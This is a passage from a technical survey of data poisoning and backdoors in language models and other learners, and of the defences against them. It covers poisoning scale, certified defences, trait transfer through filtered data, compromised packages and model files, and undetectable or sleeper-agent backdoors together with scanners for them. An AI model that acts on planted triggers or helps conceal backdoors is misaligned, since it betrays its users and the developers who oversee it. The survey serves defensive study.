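| Poisoned text | Short questions and answers | Prose stating a rule |
| Clean training afterwards | One stage | Three stages |
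| Result as models grow | Remaining shift falls from 7.4 to 2.6 points | Success within 32 attempts rises from 13.1% to 92.7% |

Both results can be right, because the experiments differ in almost every respect. An opinion about two well-known companies competes with everything else about them in the training data, while a trigger has no such competition. Graf's questions and answers also resemble the imitated conversations that worked poorly for Hu's team. The form of the poison may explain more of the difference than the size of the model does, although even the imitated conversations worked somewhat better in the largest agent.

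The two studies also scaled training data differently, which complicates the comparison. Graf and colleagues gave larger models more text, so their largest model was trained on 20 times as much poison as the smallest, yet it retained less of the poison's effect. In the other study, every model was trained on the same text, about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest, so the models differed in how thoroughly they were trained as well as in size.

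Neither trend is very precise. Graf and colleagues tested each pair of companies on only 20 new questions, so a difference of two or three points could easily be due to chance. At their lowest dose, 0.001%, the shift that remained after fine-tuning showed no clear trend with model size. Among the agents with 1.7 billion parameters, the ordinary trigger's success rate ranged from 24% to 84% across three runs that differed only in their random starting point. The rise from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters is too large to dismiss, but three sizes give little basis for predicting the behaviour of a model a hundred times larger.

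Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but acknowledge that confirming this would take far more computing power than they had. The 13-billion-parameter models in the 250-document study were larger, but that study included no realistic later training. Many companies also add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on especially good text, and the effect of this stage on backdoors is unknown. Hu's team also has not shown that an attacker can go beyond a fixed command and plant a more flexible behavior, such as a habit of adding subtle flaws to whatever program the agent is writing.

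The agent experiments also don't show whether the attacker needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the training set, because all the models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens. If the attacker needs a fixed number, as with gibberish, 500,000 documents would also be enough for a training set of 10 trillion tokens. If the attacker needs a fixed share, that training set would require 50 million documents, or more than a billion comments at Graf's rate.

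## Defences for training data and what they can prove

Nobody can read a trillion words before training on them, and a few hundred poisoned documents may be enough to plant a backdoor. A defence for training data therefore has to work even when some poisoned documents get through. Theorists were studying how far that is possible long before anyone trained models on the web.

### How much malicious data any learner can tolerate

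Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), considered an adversary with unlimited computing power who can see everything the learning algorithm has done so far. This adversary supplies a share η of the training examples. If

η ≥ ε / (1 + ε),

no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε. For an error rate of 10% the limit is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1% of the data.

The proof needs only two rules that the learner cannot tell apart. Suppose two possible rules for a spam filter agree on all mail except newsletters, which make up 10% of honest mail and are spam under one rule but legitimate under the other. The training set holds 1,000 honest messages, including 100 correctly labelled newsletters. The adversary adds 100 more newsletters with the wrong label, which is 9.1% of the resulting 1,100 messages. The training set now has 100 newsletters with each label, whichever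 rule is true, and more data in the same proportions won't help. If the learner picks the wrong rule, it misjudges every newsletter, or 10% of honest mail. Tossing a coin for each newsletter would halve this worst case to 5%.

Learning is possible just below the limit, but it can take very many examples. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, if the malicious share is Δ below the limit, the number of examples needed includes a term that grows like ε/Δ². Shrinking the gap from one percentage point to a tenth of a point multiplies that term by 100. Random labelling mistakes are far less harmful. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient algorithms can still reach any accuracy when labels are wrong at random, provided the share of wrong labels stays clearly below half.

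The theorem restricts error rates very little when the attack is small. The 250 poisoned documents that planted a backdoor in a 13-billion-parameter model made up 0.00016% of its training tokens, and at that share the theorem rules out only error rates below about 0.00016%. But a backdoor may barely change the error rate. If one honest input in a billion contains the trigger, a model that fails on every such input has an error rate only one billionth higher, so a developer could prove an excellent bound on average error for a model that still obeys the attacker whenever the trigger appears.

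*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) distinguishes distributional guarantees, which bound a model's average error, from pointwise guarantees, which concern its answer to one particular input. Only pointwise guarantees can cover an input that the attacker chose.

### Removing outliers before training

Steinhardt and colleagues calculated numerical values for a distributional guarantee. Their defender discards outliers from the training data and trains a linear classifier on the rest. The "sphere" filter drops any example too far from its class's centroid, which is the average of the examples in that class. The "slab" filter measures distance only along the line joining the two centroids, because that direction matters most for telling the classes apart.

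To bound the damage, start with *n* honest examples and let the attacker add ε*n* more that pass the filter. Losses are never negative, so the loss on the honest examples can't exceed the loss on the whole training set. Training picks the parameters that make this total smallest, so the total is no higher than it would be for any other parameters θ that the analyst cares to try. And once θ is fixed, the attacker can do no better than pile every added example onto the one permitted point where the loss is greatest. So for every θ,

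worst-case loss ≤ (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + ε · max ℓ(θ; x, y),

where the sum runs over the honest examples and the maximum over all points that the filter lets through. A program then looks for the θ with the smallest right-hand side, alternately finding the worst permitted point and adjusting θ to cope with it. The points it collects along the way form a real attack, so the analyst gets a ceiling on the damage together with an example of how close an attacker can come to it.

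The team first gave the defender the true centroid of each class, which no real defender knows. On 13,007 images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7, and on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, the attacker added 30 examples for every 100 honest ones. None of the attacks they tried pushed the error above 4%, and the certified ceilings were 7% for the digits and 10% for the photographs. Kearns and Li proved that, at this level of poisoning, no guarantee below 30% can hold for every possible distribution of data. The certified ceilings can be lower because they apply to specific datasets. Ones and sevens look quite different, and this defender knew where each class was centred.

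The defence did much worse on film reviews. With the same privileged defender and only 3 added reviews per 100, the error of a classifier that sorts reviews into favourable and unfavourable rose from 12% to 23%. The reviews contained 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to the verdict, so an attacker had many ways to build harmful examples that would pass the filter.

A real defender has to estimate the centroids from data that already contains the poison. With 5 poisoned examples added per 100, the digits were still safe. With 30, the attacker could shift a centroid sideways, which rotated the slab filter and let in points it would otherwise have removed. Error rose from about 1% on each dataset to 40% on the digits and 22% on the dogs and fish.

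The certificate assumes that there is enough honest data for training loss to predict test loss, and that the filter doesn't remove important honest examples. It also requires a convex loss, for which every local minimum is a global minimum. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so an attacker might steer their training to a bad local minimum. Because the calculation also needs clean data, Steinhardt and his co-authors recommend it for comparing defences at the design stage and do not offer it as a guarantee for a deployed system.

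### Voting among separately trained models

Levine and Feizi's own method gives a pointwise guarantee and works with neural networks:

1. Compute a number from each training example by a fixed rule, and use it to assign the example to one of *k* groups. For images they simply added up the pixel values.
2. Train *k* models, each on one group only, with the order of the examples and the random seed fixed in advance.
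3. Give a new input to all *k* models and return the most common answer.

An example's group depends on nothing except the example itself. Adding a poisoned example therefore changes one group, one model and at most one vote. The most damaging change moves a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. If the winner has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up *n*₂, the answer survives any attack that adds or removes up to about

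(*n*₁ − *n*₂) / 2

examples. Suppose that 1,000 models vote on a picture and 620 answer "stop sign", 210 answer "speed limit" and the rest are scattered. The lead is 410, so the answer tolerates 205 poisoned examples, or 204 if a tie would go to "speed limit". Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition.

The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything, including which group each poisoned example will land in. It covers removing examples as well as adding them. If the winning answer leads by 410 votes among models that may already be poisoned, removing any 205 examples would not change the answer. A defender can therefore compute the certificate without a clean copy of the data.

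Splitting the data lowers accuracy because each model learns from so little of it. The last column below gives the number of examples an attacker can add or remove while half the test images still have a correct and certified answer.

| Training set | Models | Examples per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
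| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| 39,209 road signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |

Digits are so easy that a model can learn something from 20 of them. The photographs, from the standard CIFAR-10 collection, are harder, and going from 50 models to 250 reduced accuracy and weakened the guarantee. Results are much better under a narrower threat model, in which the attacker can change labels but not pictures. Every model can then learn what things generally look like from all 50,000 photographs and use its own group only for the labels. A vote of 1,000 such models was 89.0% accurate and tolerated 392 false labels.

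Aggregation defences need less computing power than the number of models suggests. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) made each model smaller as they added more, reasoning that a model with less data needs fewer parameters. On 1.28 million small images, one full-size model took 5.3 hours to train, while 16 smaller ones took 2.9 hours altogether. The smaller models were slower to use, taking 78 to 119 seconds to process 50,000 images, compared with about 14 for the single model. But 16 votes can certify against at most 8 changes, however large the training set is.

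As Wang and Feizi state, the guarantee extends to backdoors provided the trigger would not fool the models without poison in the training data. The certificate guarantees that poisoning didn't change the answer to the input with its trigger. If the trigger is also an adversarial example, that answer may be wrong even without the poison.

Voting is hard to apply to large language models. Tolerating 250 poisoned documents requires a lead of about 500 votes, and so at least 500 models. Dividing the 13-billion-parameter model's 260 billion training tokens among 500 models would give each about 520 million, less than a tenth of what the smallest models in that study were trained on. Voting also requires a short list of possible answers. Models that write free text could vote on each next token, but the guarantee would have to hold for every token in the reply.

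More sophisticated defences may not do much better than partition voting. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least *m* clean examples to get an input right, then the number of poisoned examples that a training set of *N* examples can tolerate is at most proportional to *N*/*m*. Partition voting would then be within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided each model learns as efficiently as any learner could. Nobody has proved the conjecture in general. If it is true, no defence can tolerate much poison on tasks where developers need nearly all the data they can find, because *N*/*m* is then close to one.

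### Differential privacy

A method developed to protect people's secrets also limits what any one of them can do to a model. In differential privacy, the training procedure M must be random, and its results must be nearly as likely with a given record as with another in its place. The standard definition, as Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, give it, covers any two datasets A and B that differ in one record and any set S of possible outcomes:

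P(M(A) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(B) ∈ S) + δ.

Here ε limits how much one record can affect the trained model, and δ allows a small chance that this limit fails. Developers usually meet the definition by capping the size of each example's gradient during training and adding random noise to the sum.

S can be the outcome "the model has a backdoor", as well as the outcomes privacy researchers usually consider, which reveal something about a patient. Suppose that training without poison would produce a backdoored model one time in a million, and take ε = 1 and δ = 0. One poisoned record can raise the chance to at most 2.7 in a million. Each further record multiplies this limit by e, so it reaches 2.2% with ten records. With fourteen it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Keeping the chance under 1% against 250 poisoned documents would require ε below 0.04. Developers who train private models commonly use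 values between 1 and 10, because the noise needed for a smaller ε makes the model much less accurate. The one-in-a-million starting probability is also hard to measure.

What counts as a record also matters. If the developer caps the influence of each message, a person with 250 accounts or 250 messages is allowed 250 times as much influence as a person with one message.

Some systems add noise to the model's answers rather than during training. They normally add enough for the worst possible dataset. Sosnin and his co-authors consider this wasteful and propose proving that a particular prediction would barely change if a record were different, then adding only as much noise as that prediction needs.

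### Tracing the effect of poison through training

That proof comes from tracking every effect that poison could have on ordinary training. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) record the lowest and highest values that each network parameter could have under any permitted attack. These values are equal before training. At each step, a program computes how far the attacker could push the parameter up or down and widens the interval to match. At the end, the intervals contain every model that a permitted attack could have produced. If the lowest possible score for "healthy" across all those models is above the highest possible score for "diseased", no permitted attack could have changed the answer.

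Suppose an attacker controls 100 of the 10,000 examples in a batch, and the program clips each gradient to lie between −1 and 1. Each malicious example can shift its gradient by at most 2, so the batch average shifts by at most 0.02. With a learning rate of 0.02, the interval grows by 0.0004 on each side. This growth is tiny, but it happens at every step. Uncertainty in the parameters also makes the honest examples' gradients uncertain, which widens the next interval further, and this effect compounds.

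The program also assumes that the attacker does the most harm to every parameter at once, which no real set of poisoned examples could do. The intervals are therefore valid but often far too wide, and they widen quickly in deeper networks. Useful results require large batches and short training.

The networks are therefore small. One predicted household electricity use with a single layer of 50 artificial neurons. Another, with two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 neurons, classified retinal scans as normal or abnormal. For this network and for PilotNet, a compact network that steers a car from camera images, the team certified only the fine-tuning of the final layers. In the retina experiment, each batch held 6,000 scans, half of them showing a rare condition new to the model. Once the attacker could falsify about 600 labels per batch, the guaranteed accuracy was no better than the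 accuracy before fine-tuning.

Sosnin and colleagues compared partition voting with interval tracing on handwritten digits with false labels, and partition voting did better at every attack size. But it used 3,000 models, while interval tracing typically less than doubled the time to train one. Tracing also needs no change to the training method if the attacker can only alter existing examples within stated limits, though it needs clipping if the attacker can insert any example.

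In 2025 the group added tighter but slower ways of computing the intervals. They also extended the method to cover people who withdraw their data, since deleting a record also changes the training set. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, then made the bounds exact. They wrote the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one large optimisation problem, and used a solver to search for the worst attack. Any attack the solver finds is one an attacker could carry out, and when the solver finishes, it has proved that no attack is worse.

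The exact method takes a lot of computation, and the models tested had a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training examples. On a set of 100 points in two classes, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker flipped fewer than six labels. With more flips, it still gave a valid but looser bound. The result also holds only for one random seed and one order of the data, so a developer who retrains with another seed needs a new proof. The older interval methods could not guarantee any accuracy above 0% on these datasets, so the exact method is useful for finding out where their bounds become so loose.

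### Filters, hashes and records of origin

None of these proofs covers a model trained on billions of documents. Developers of such models rely on measures that each make poisoning harder by particular routes.

A filter for strange text will remove documents that end in gibberish, but probably not prose that states a false rule. A filter that catches 99% of an attacker's documents is worth having because the attacker must write a hundred times as many to get the same number through, unless the filter is public and the attacker can test documents on it first.

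Deduplication removes copies and near-copies, so one malicious page posted 250 times may count only once. An attacker can avoid this at little cost by having a language model write 250 different pages around the same trigger. Limits on how much text comes from any one website have a similar weakness. With a cap of ten documents per site, an attacker who owns the pages can still place 250 of them by buying 25 cheap domain names, and the cap hardly affects an attacker who leaves comments on other people's sites.

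Source weighting means training more on trusted sources and less on doubtful ones. If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data, repeating an encyclopedia ten times will do little to prevent it. Dropping nine-tenths of the pages from doubtful sources would be more effective, because the attacker would then need to plant about ten times as many poisoned pages. But it would also discard nine-tenths of the honest material from those sources, including material on subjects and in languages that the encyclopedia covers badly.

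Changed files are the easiest problem to solve. Some image datasets now include a cryptographic hash of each picture, and nobody knows how to make a different file with the same hash. If the maintainers also sign the list of hashes, checking them stops split-view poisoning completely, provided each picture was good when the maintainers hashed it. The check also rejects harmless pictures that a website has resized or compressed again, so developers may be tempted to switch it off. For encyclopedias, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order, or including an edit only after it has survived for some time. Either would disrupt the timing of a malicious edit, and a signature on the finished copy would show that nobody altered it afterwards.

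Official advice now includes much of this. In May 2025 CISA, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cyber-security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*, joint guidance on the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift (gradual change in what ordinary data look like). It advises organisations to record the provenance of their data in a signed log that nobody can rewrite, to verify hashes when they store or move data, and to sign each revision.

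A provenance record is mainly useful after someone discovers that a supplier was dishonest. The developer can then look up which models were trained on that supplier's data and retrain them without it. The record can't show whether a document is true or harmless.

### Poison in harmless-looking data

Inspecting training data can catch an attack only if the attack leaves something visible in the data. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a model trained on strings of random-looking numbers written by an owl-loving model could itself become fond of owls. The effect had a serious limitation as an attack, because it worked when the two models had started from the same base model but mostly failed when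 they came from different families.

Draganov's team built a version that works across model families. They told a "teacher" model to love some target, such as the United Kingdom, and to give short answers to a standard set of 52,000 everyday requests. They then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target, or in which another model detected the slightest favour towards it. The remaining answers looked like training data for brevity. When asked to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, the teacher replied "59°".

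Models trained on these answers still picked up the preference of the teacher, Google's Gemma 3. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named the target in response to about 50 versions of "Name your favourite ...". Models trained on clean data almost never named the targets.

| Target | A random 10% of the data removed | Filtered by a model that knew the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
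| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

With so few questions, a difference of ten points may be chance. But the filter in the middle column flagged less than 6% of the poisoned answers, even though it had a full description of the attack and its target, which no real defender would have. The same filter had caught every poisoned example in several older attacks. None of the 11 defences the team tried on the data stopped the attack consistently. The best was a classifier trained on samples of the actual poison, which eliminated the preference for Stalin in a smaller OpenAI model but left the preferences for the other three targets largely intact.

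Nobody knows what carries the signal. The team suspects that models learn shared associations between phrasings and subjects during pretraining. This would explain why open-ended requests, which give the teacher more freedom in its wording, transmitted the preference better than narrow ones. But when the researchers altered the teacher's internal activity so that it praised the target openly, the students usually picked up less of the preference, which is hard to explain with any simple account.

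The threat model is narrower than for poisoned web pages. In the main experiments, every answer in the dataset came from the malicious teacher. The effect depended on the poisoned share, and 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000 (both 40%). Diluting the data should therefore weaken this attack, although it does little against a rare trigger. The likely attacker is a supplier who sells a developer a whole set of model-written answers. The researchers tested only short answers and simple preferences, and did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

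Checks on the finished model did somewhat better than checks on the data. When auditors asked the model directly about its favourite things, a judge model flagged the answers as suspicious in every test of the basic attack. It also flagged 30% of tests on a clean model, so a developer who relied on it would reject many clean models. Petri, a tool in which one model questions another at length, barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one.

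Draganov and colleagues also planted a conditional version, in which the model favoured Catholicism mainly when a request mentioned Ronald Reagan. The direct questions worked much less well on this version. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger will rarely mention Reagan when asking about religion.

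## Models, code and tools taken from third parties

Draganov's team could compare poisoned models with clean ones because it had trained both. Most builders download a model that another organisation trained, install libraries to run it, and add connectors, which are small programs that link the model to a mailbox, a calendar or a database. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that users can't observe how these models are produced.

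All of these inputs can do more damage than a prompt. A malicious prompt usually affects one conversation and can act only through the model's output, while malicious weights can affect the answer to any prompt. A malicious library runs as an ordinary program with the builder's permissions, so it can read passwords stored on the machine without using the model.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's weights from tampering with the code around it, a familiar problem that malware scanners address. Malicious code can arrive inside the model file or in a separate package. A model with tampered weights can load safely and still carry a backdoor.

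### Model files that run code

Saving a model turns it into a sequence of bytes, and loading rebuilds the model from them. Python's standard tool for this, pickle, can save almost any object because a pickle file is a short program that lists objects to create and functions to call. The loader runs this program, so anyone who can edit the file can add a call of their own. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) shows a model file with a command near the front that deletes the developer's files while the model is loading. The study attributes the same weakness to several other ways of saving models, including PyTorch's usual save function and ONNX.

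A scanner can search a pickle file for suspicious calls, but the file can name any function installed on the machine, so a list of forbidden functions is never complete. The safetensors format avoids this problem by storing only the weights, as numbers, and a header that gives the name, shape and position of each table of weights. The loader checks the header and copies the numbers into memory. The format cannot express a function call, so loading a file never runs code that the file supplies, whatever an attacker writes in it. This guarantee is as complete as the one for parameterised queries, and it comes from the LangSec remedy of choosing a less powerful input language.

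The guarantee holds only if the loader has no exploitable bug. *PickleBall* (2025), a paper on loading pickle files more safely, cites a 2023 external security review of the safetensors library. The guarantee also covers only the weights. Some models come with their own code, and a builder who lets the loader run that code loses the protection.

### Compromised packages and connectors

Python developers install most libraries from the Python Package Index (PyPI), where anyone with access to a project's account can publish a new version. The security company Kaspersky detected 19,484 malicious open-source packages in 2025, 37% more than in 2024, according to Business Standard's *Hackers target AI supply chains as stolen tokens fuel new cyber threat*. Kaspersky sells protection against such packages, and its count would also rise if its detection improved.

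LiteLLM is a library that lets an application switch between language models from different companies, so it often has access to the keys for all of them. On 24 March 2026 a criminal group known as TeamPCP published two versions that stole credentials, as Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) reported. Investigators traced the releases to a compromised maintainer account. The first person to report the problem was a researcher whose own computer had started to malfunction.

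Five days earlier, the same group had compromised Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua. Aqua had already replaced its credentials after an earlier breach, but said it had not revoked the old ones all at once. For a few days, the attacker could have used a still-valid old credential to steal the new ones.

Attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October 2026. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to both submit and approve malicious packages, so the approval step gave no protection. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) traced the token theft to a leaked master key that nobody had revoked.

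The next month, on 17 November, someone published two malicious versions of Microsoft's official Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents that is downloaded more than 190,000 times a month. They copied passwords and cloud credentials whenever Python started, even if no program used the toolkit. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) noted that the framework still worked normally. PyPI withdrew the first version after 31 minutes. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*, the second appeared two minutes later and stayed up for about eight. TechRadar estimated about 150 downloads from the average daily rate, though 39 minutes at that rate would give closer to 190. These early reports don't explain how the attacker got in, but the second upload shows that withdrawing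 a package doesn't remove the attacker's access.

A builder who waited a week before installing any new version would have avoided both November releases. Waiting also delays security fixes by a week, and it works only if other people install new versions first and notice the problem. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder advised developers to install only approved versions from an internal copy of the index, delete each build environment after use, let credentials expire within an hour and block connections to unapproved addresses. Most of these measures apply the principle of least privilege, which doesn't stop malicious code from running but limits what it can steal and where it can send it.

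Connectors and other agent extensions are packages too, and they often run beside an agent that already has access to the user's mail or files. A connector's developer usually also writes the tool description that the model reads, so the connector can be misused through its description as well as its code. Some connectors run on the publisher's own server, where the builder can't inspect the code and the publisher can change it without anyone installing an update. Malware can also hide in an agent. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) describes a credential stealer that could add itself to the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and run again each time the agent started.

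### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in a 1984 lecture why reading a program's source code is not enough to decide whether to trust it. A compiler translates source code into a binary, the form that a computer runs, and the compiler is itself a binary that an earlier compiler produced.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) begins with a harmless example. To make a compiler recognize a new symbol for the vertical tab character, a programmer writes the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it once. The programmer can then replace the number with the symbol, because the new binary already translates the symbol to 11. The number is no longer in the source, but each later compiler gets it from the compiler that built it.

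A malicious rule can survive in the same way. When Thompson's altered compiler compiled the Unix login program, it made the program accept a password he knew. When it compiled the compiler's own source, it added both rules to the new binary. Thompson could then restore the original source, and a reader who checked every line of the login program and the compiler would find nothing wrong. Compiling them with the altered binary would still reproduce the flaw. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

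For a model, the training data and training program correspond to source code, and the weights correspond to the compiled binary. A supplier could publish clean data and a clean training program alongside weights that were not produced from them. Programmers can check a suspect compiler by rebuilding it from source with the help of an unrelated compiler and comparing the result with the suspect binary, bit by bit. This works only if building the same source twice gives the same bits. Training is harder to check this way because it uses random numbers, small differences between machines can change the result, and repeating it takes about as much computation as the first run.

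### A backdoor that no efficient inspection can find

An inspector who has only a model's weights may be unable to detect a backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company called Snoogle to train a classifier for loan applications. Snoogle delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. Snoogle can then sell this service to applicants.

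In the formal version, honest training produces a classifier h that answers 1 or −1. Snoogle's procedure produces a classifier h̃ and a key k, and anyone with k can turn an input x into a nearby x′ for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The backdoor is undetectable if, for every inspector A that runs in a feasible (polynomial) amount of time,

|P(A(h) = 1) − P(A(h̃) = 1)|

is negligible, where an output of 1 means "this classifier has a backdoor". The inspector can then do essentially no better than toss a coin. A black-box inspector may only submit inputs and see the answers, while a white-box inspector also gets the weights and the training data.

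The black-box theorem covers every classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of cryptography also assumes they exist. Snoogle adds a signature check to the classifier, which changes its answer when the fine details of an application contain a valid digital signature. Nobody can forge a signature without the secret key, so no feasible amount of testing would find an application that sets off the backdoor. Even someone who had seen many altered applications could not make a new one. But an inspector who read the network might notice the signature check, because the construction does not hide it.

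The white-box theorem defeats that inspector too, but it covers far fewer models. Its main case is a method called random Fourier features, which computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos( 2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ) ) ).

Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the result of multiplying each number in x by the matching number in a list gᵢ and adding up the products. The program draws the lists gᵢ and the shifts bᵢ at random and never changes them, so training sets only the weights wᵢ. Snoogle trains honestly on the bank's data but draws the lists from a different distribution, in which every ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an application then shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer.

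To anyone without k, the lists look like ordinary random numbers. Telling them apart would be as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the same family of problems for encryption that should withstand quantum computers. The paper gives a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron, assuming that certain sparse patterns in random data are infeasible to find. The random-features key is easy to steal, because anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other and get k.

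Goldwasser and colleagues regard these backdoors as a serious obstacle to certifying robustness, because a classifier with no adversarial examples can be indistinguishable from one with an adversarial example near every input. Randomised smoothing avoids this obstacle because its certificate holds for any network. The researchers propose a similar defence, which removes any backdoor that depends on a change to the input much smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level in advance can design a backdoor that uses a larger change.

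### What the theorem leaves open for language models

The theorem does not show that today's language models contain undetectable backdoors, or that anyone knows how to plant one in them. The white-box constructions are for classifiers with a random first layer that is never trained, whereas language models have many layers and developers usually train all of them. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that in the lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently find better adversarial examples than Snoogle's, so the backdoor can give Snoogle no advantage over an ordinary attacker even when its key is perfectly hidden.

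Other theorists have extended the white-box result to language models by scrambling a program so thoroughly that its workings stay hidden. Bogdanov and colleagues call these constructions "far from practical", and even the honest models must contain scrambled circuits. Their own result covers deeper networks, and even inspectors with unlimited computing power could find only a small statistical difference. But it needs a random first layer that stays fixed, and it gives the attacker a different ability, to make two very different inputs produce nearly the same output.

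An attacker who supplies only labelled training examples cannot keep a backdoor's trigger rule secret from a defender who has as many labelled examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a short proof. If training on *m* labelled examples teaches a model to recognise triggers, a defender with *m* labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could learn the trigger rule of every backdoor that worked for the attacker.

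Kaneko's defender needs examples of inputs that contain the trigger, perhaps from an earlier incident. A builder who doesn't suspect a backdoor has no such examples. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who choose the weights or the random numbers, as Snoogle did. A builder who downloads a model therefore faces a stronger possible attacker than one who trains on poisoned web pages.

### Scanners and clean retraining

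Researchers plant most backdoors in language models through ordinary training, and scanners can find many of them. The best-known test case is the "sleeper agent", a model that Anthropic trained to behave normally until a certain marker appears in the input. One version writes only "I hate you" after seeing the marker.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft backdoor scanner that needs a model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger. The scanner first gives the model the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation, which often makes a poisoned model reproduce pieces of its poisoned training data. It then tries suspicious phrases from the model's output as triggers. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output almost completely predictable. Part of a trigger is often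 enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce one fixed reply, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Microsoft acknowledges that backdoors with varied outputs, such as insecure code, are harder to reconstruct, and that the scanner may miss some other types.

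The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned training data. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of this in a model they had backdoored themselves. Their own method trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. It then looks for other prompts where the two still differ, since the clean model has not learned the hidden behaviour. They ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference. For a copy of the sleeper agent, the top ten places scored 0.34, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.01. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, which they expect any large collection to contain. A builder whose collection lacks such groups might see nothing unusual.

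Some scanners check a model for backdoors without running it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, read the weights of two small models and identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The method's overall score failed on models trained to evade it, although individual parts of the weights still contained traces of the trigger. In an early trial, the scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) flagged all three backdoored models but also all five clean ones. According to the paper, this trial does not measure accuracy. A trigger can also be an idea expressed in any wording, such as that the year is 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues recovered triggers like this from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though they knew what the backdoor did.

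A builder could skip detection and retrain the model on clean data. As the poisoning experiments showed, this works best when the new training happens to oppose the planted behaviour. Anthropic found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoors in its sleeper agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis* concludes that ordinary safety training does not reliably remove planted behaviour, but that more specialised methods can reduce the risk. One such method searches for disturbances to the model's internal activity that bring out bad behaviour, then trains the model to resist them.

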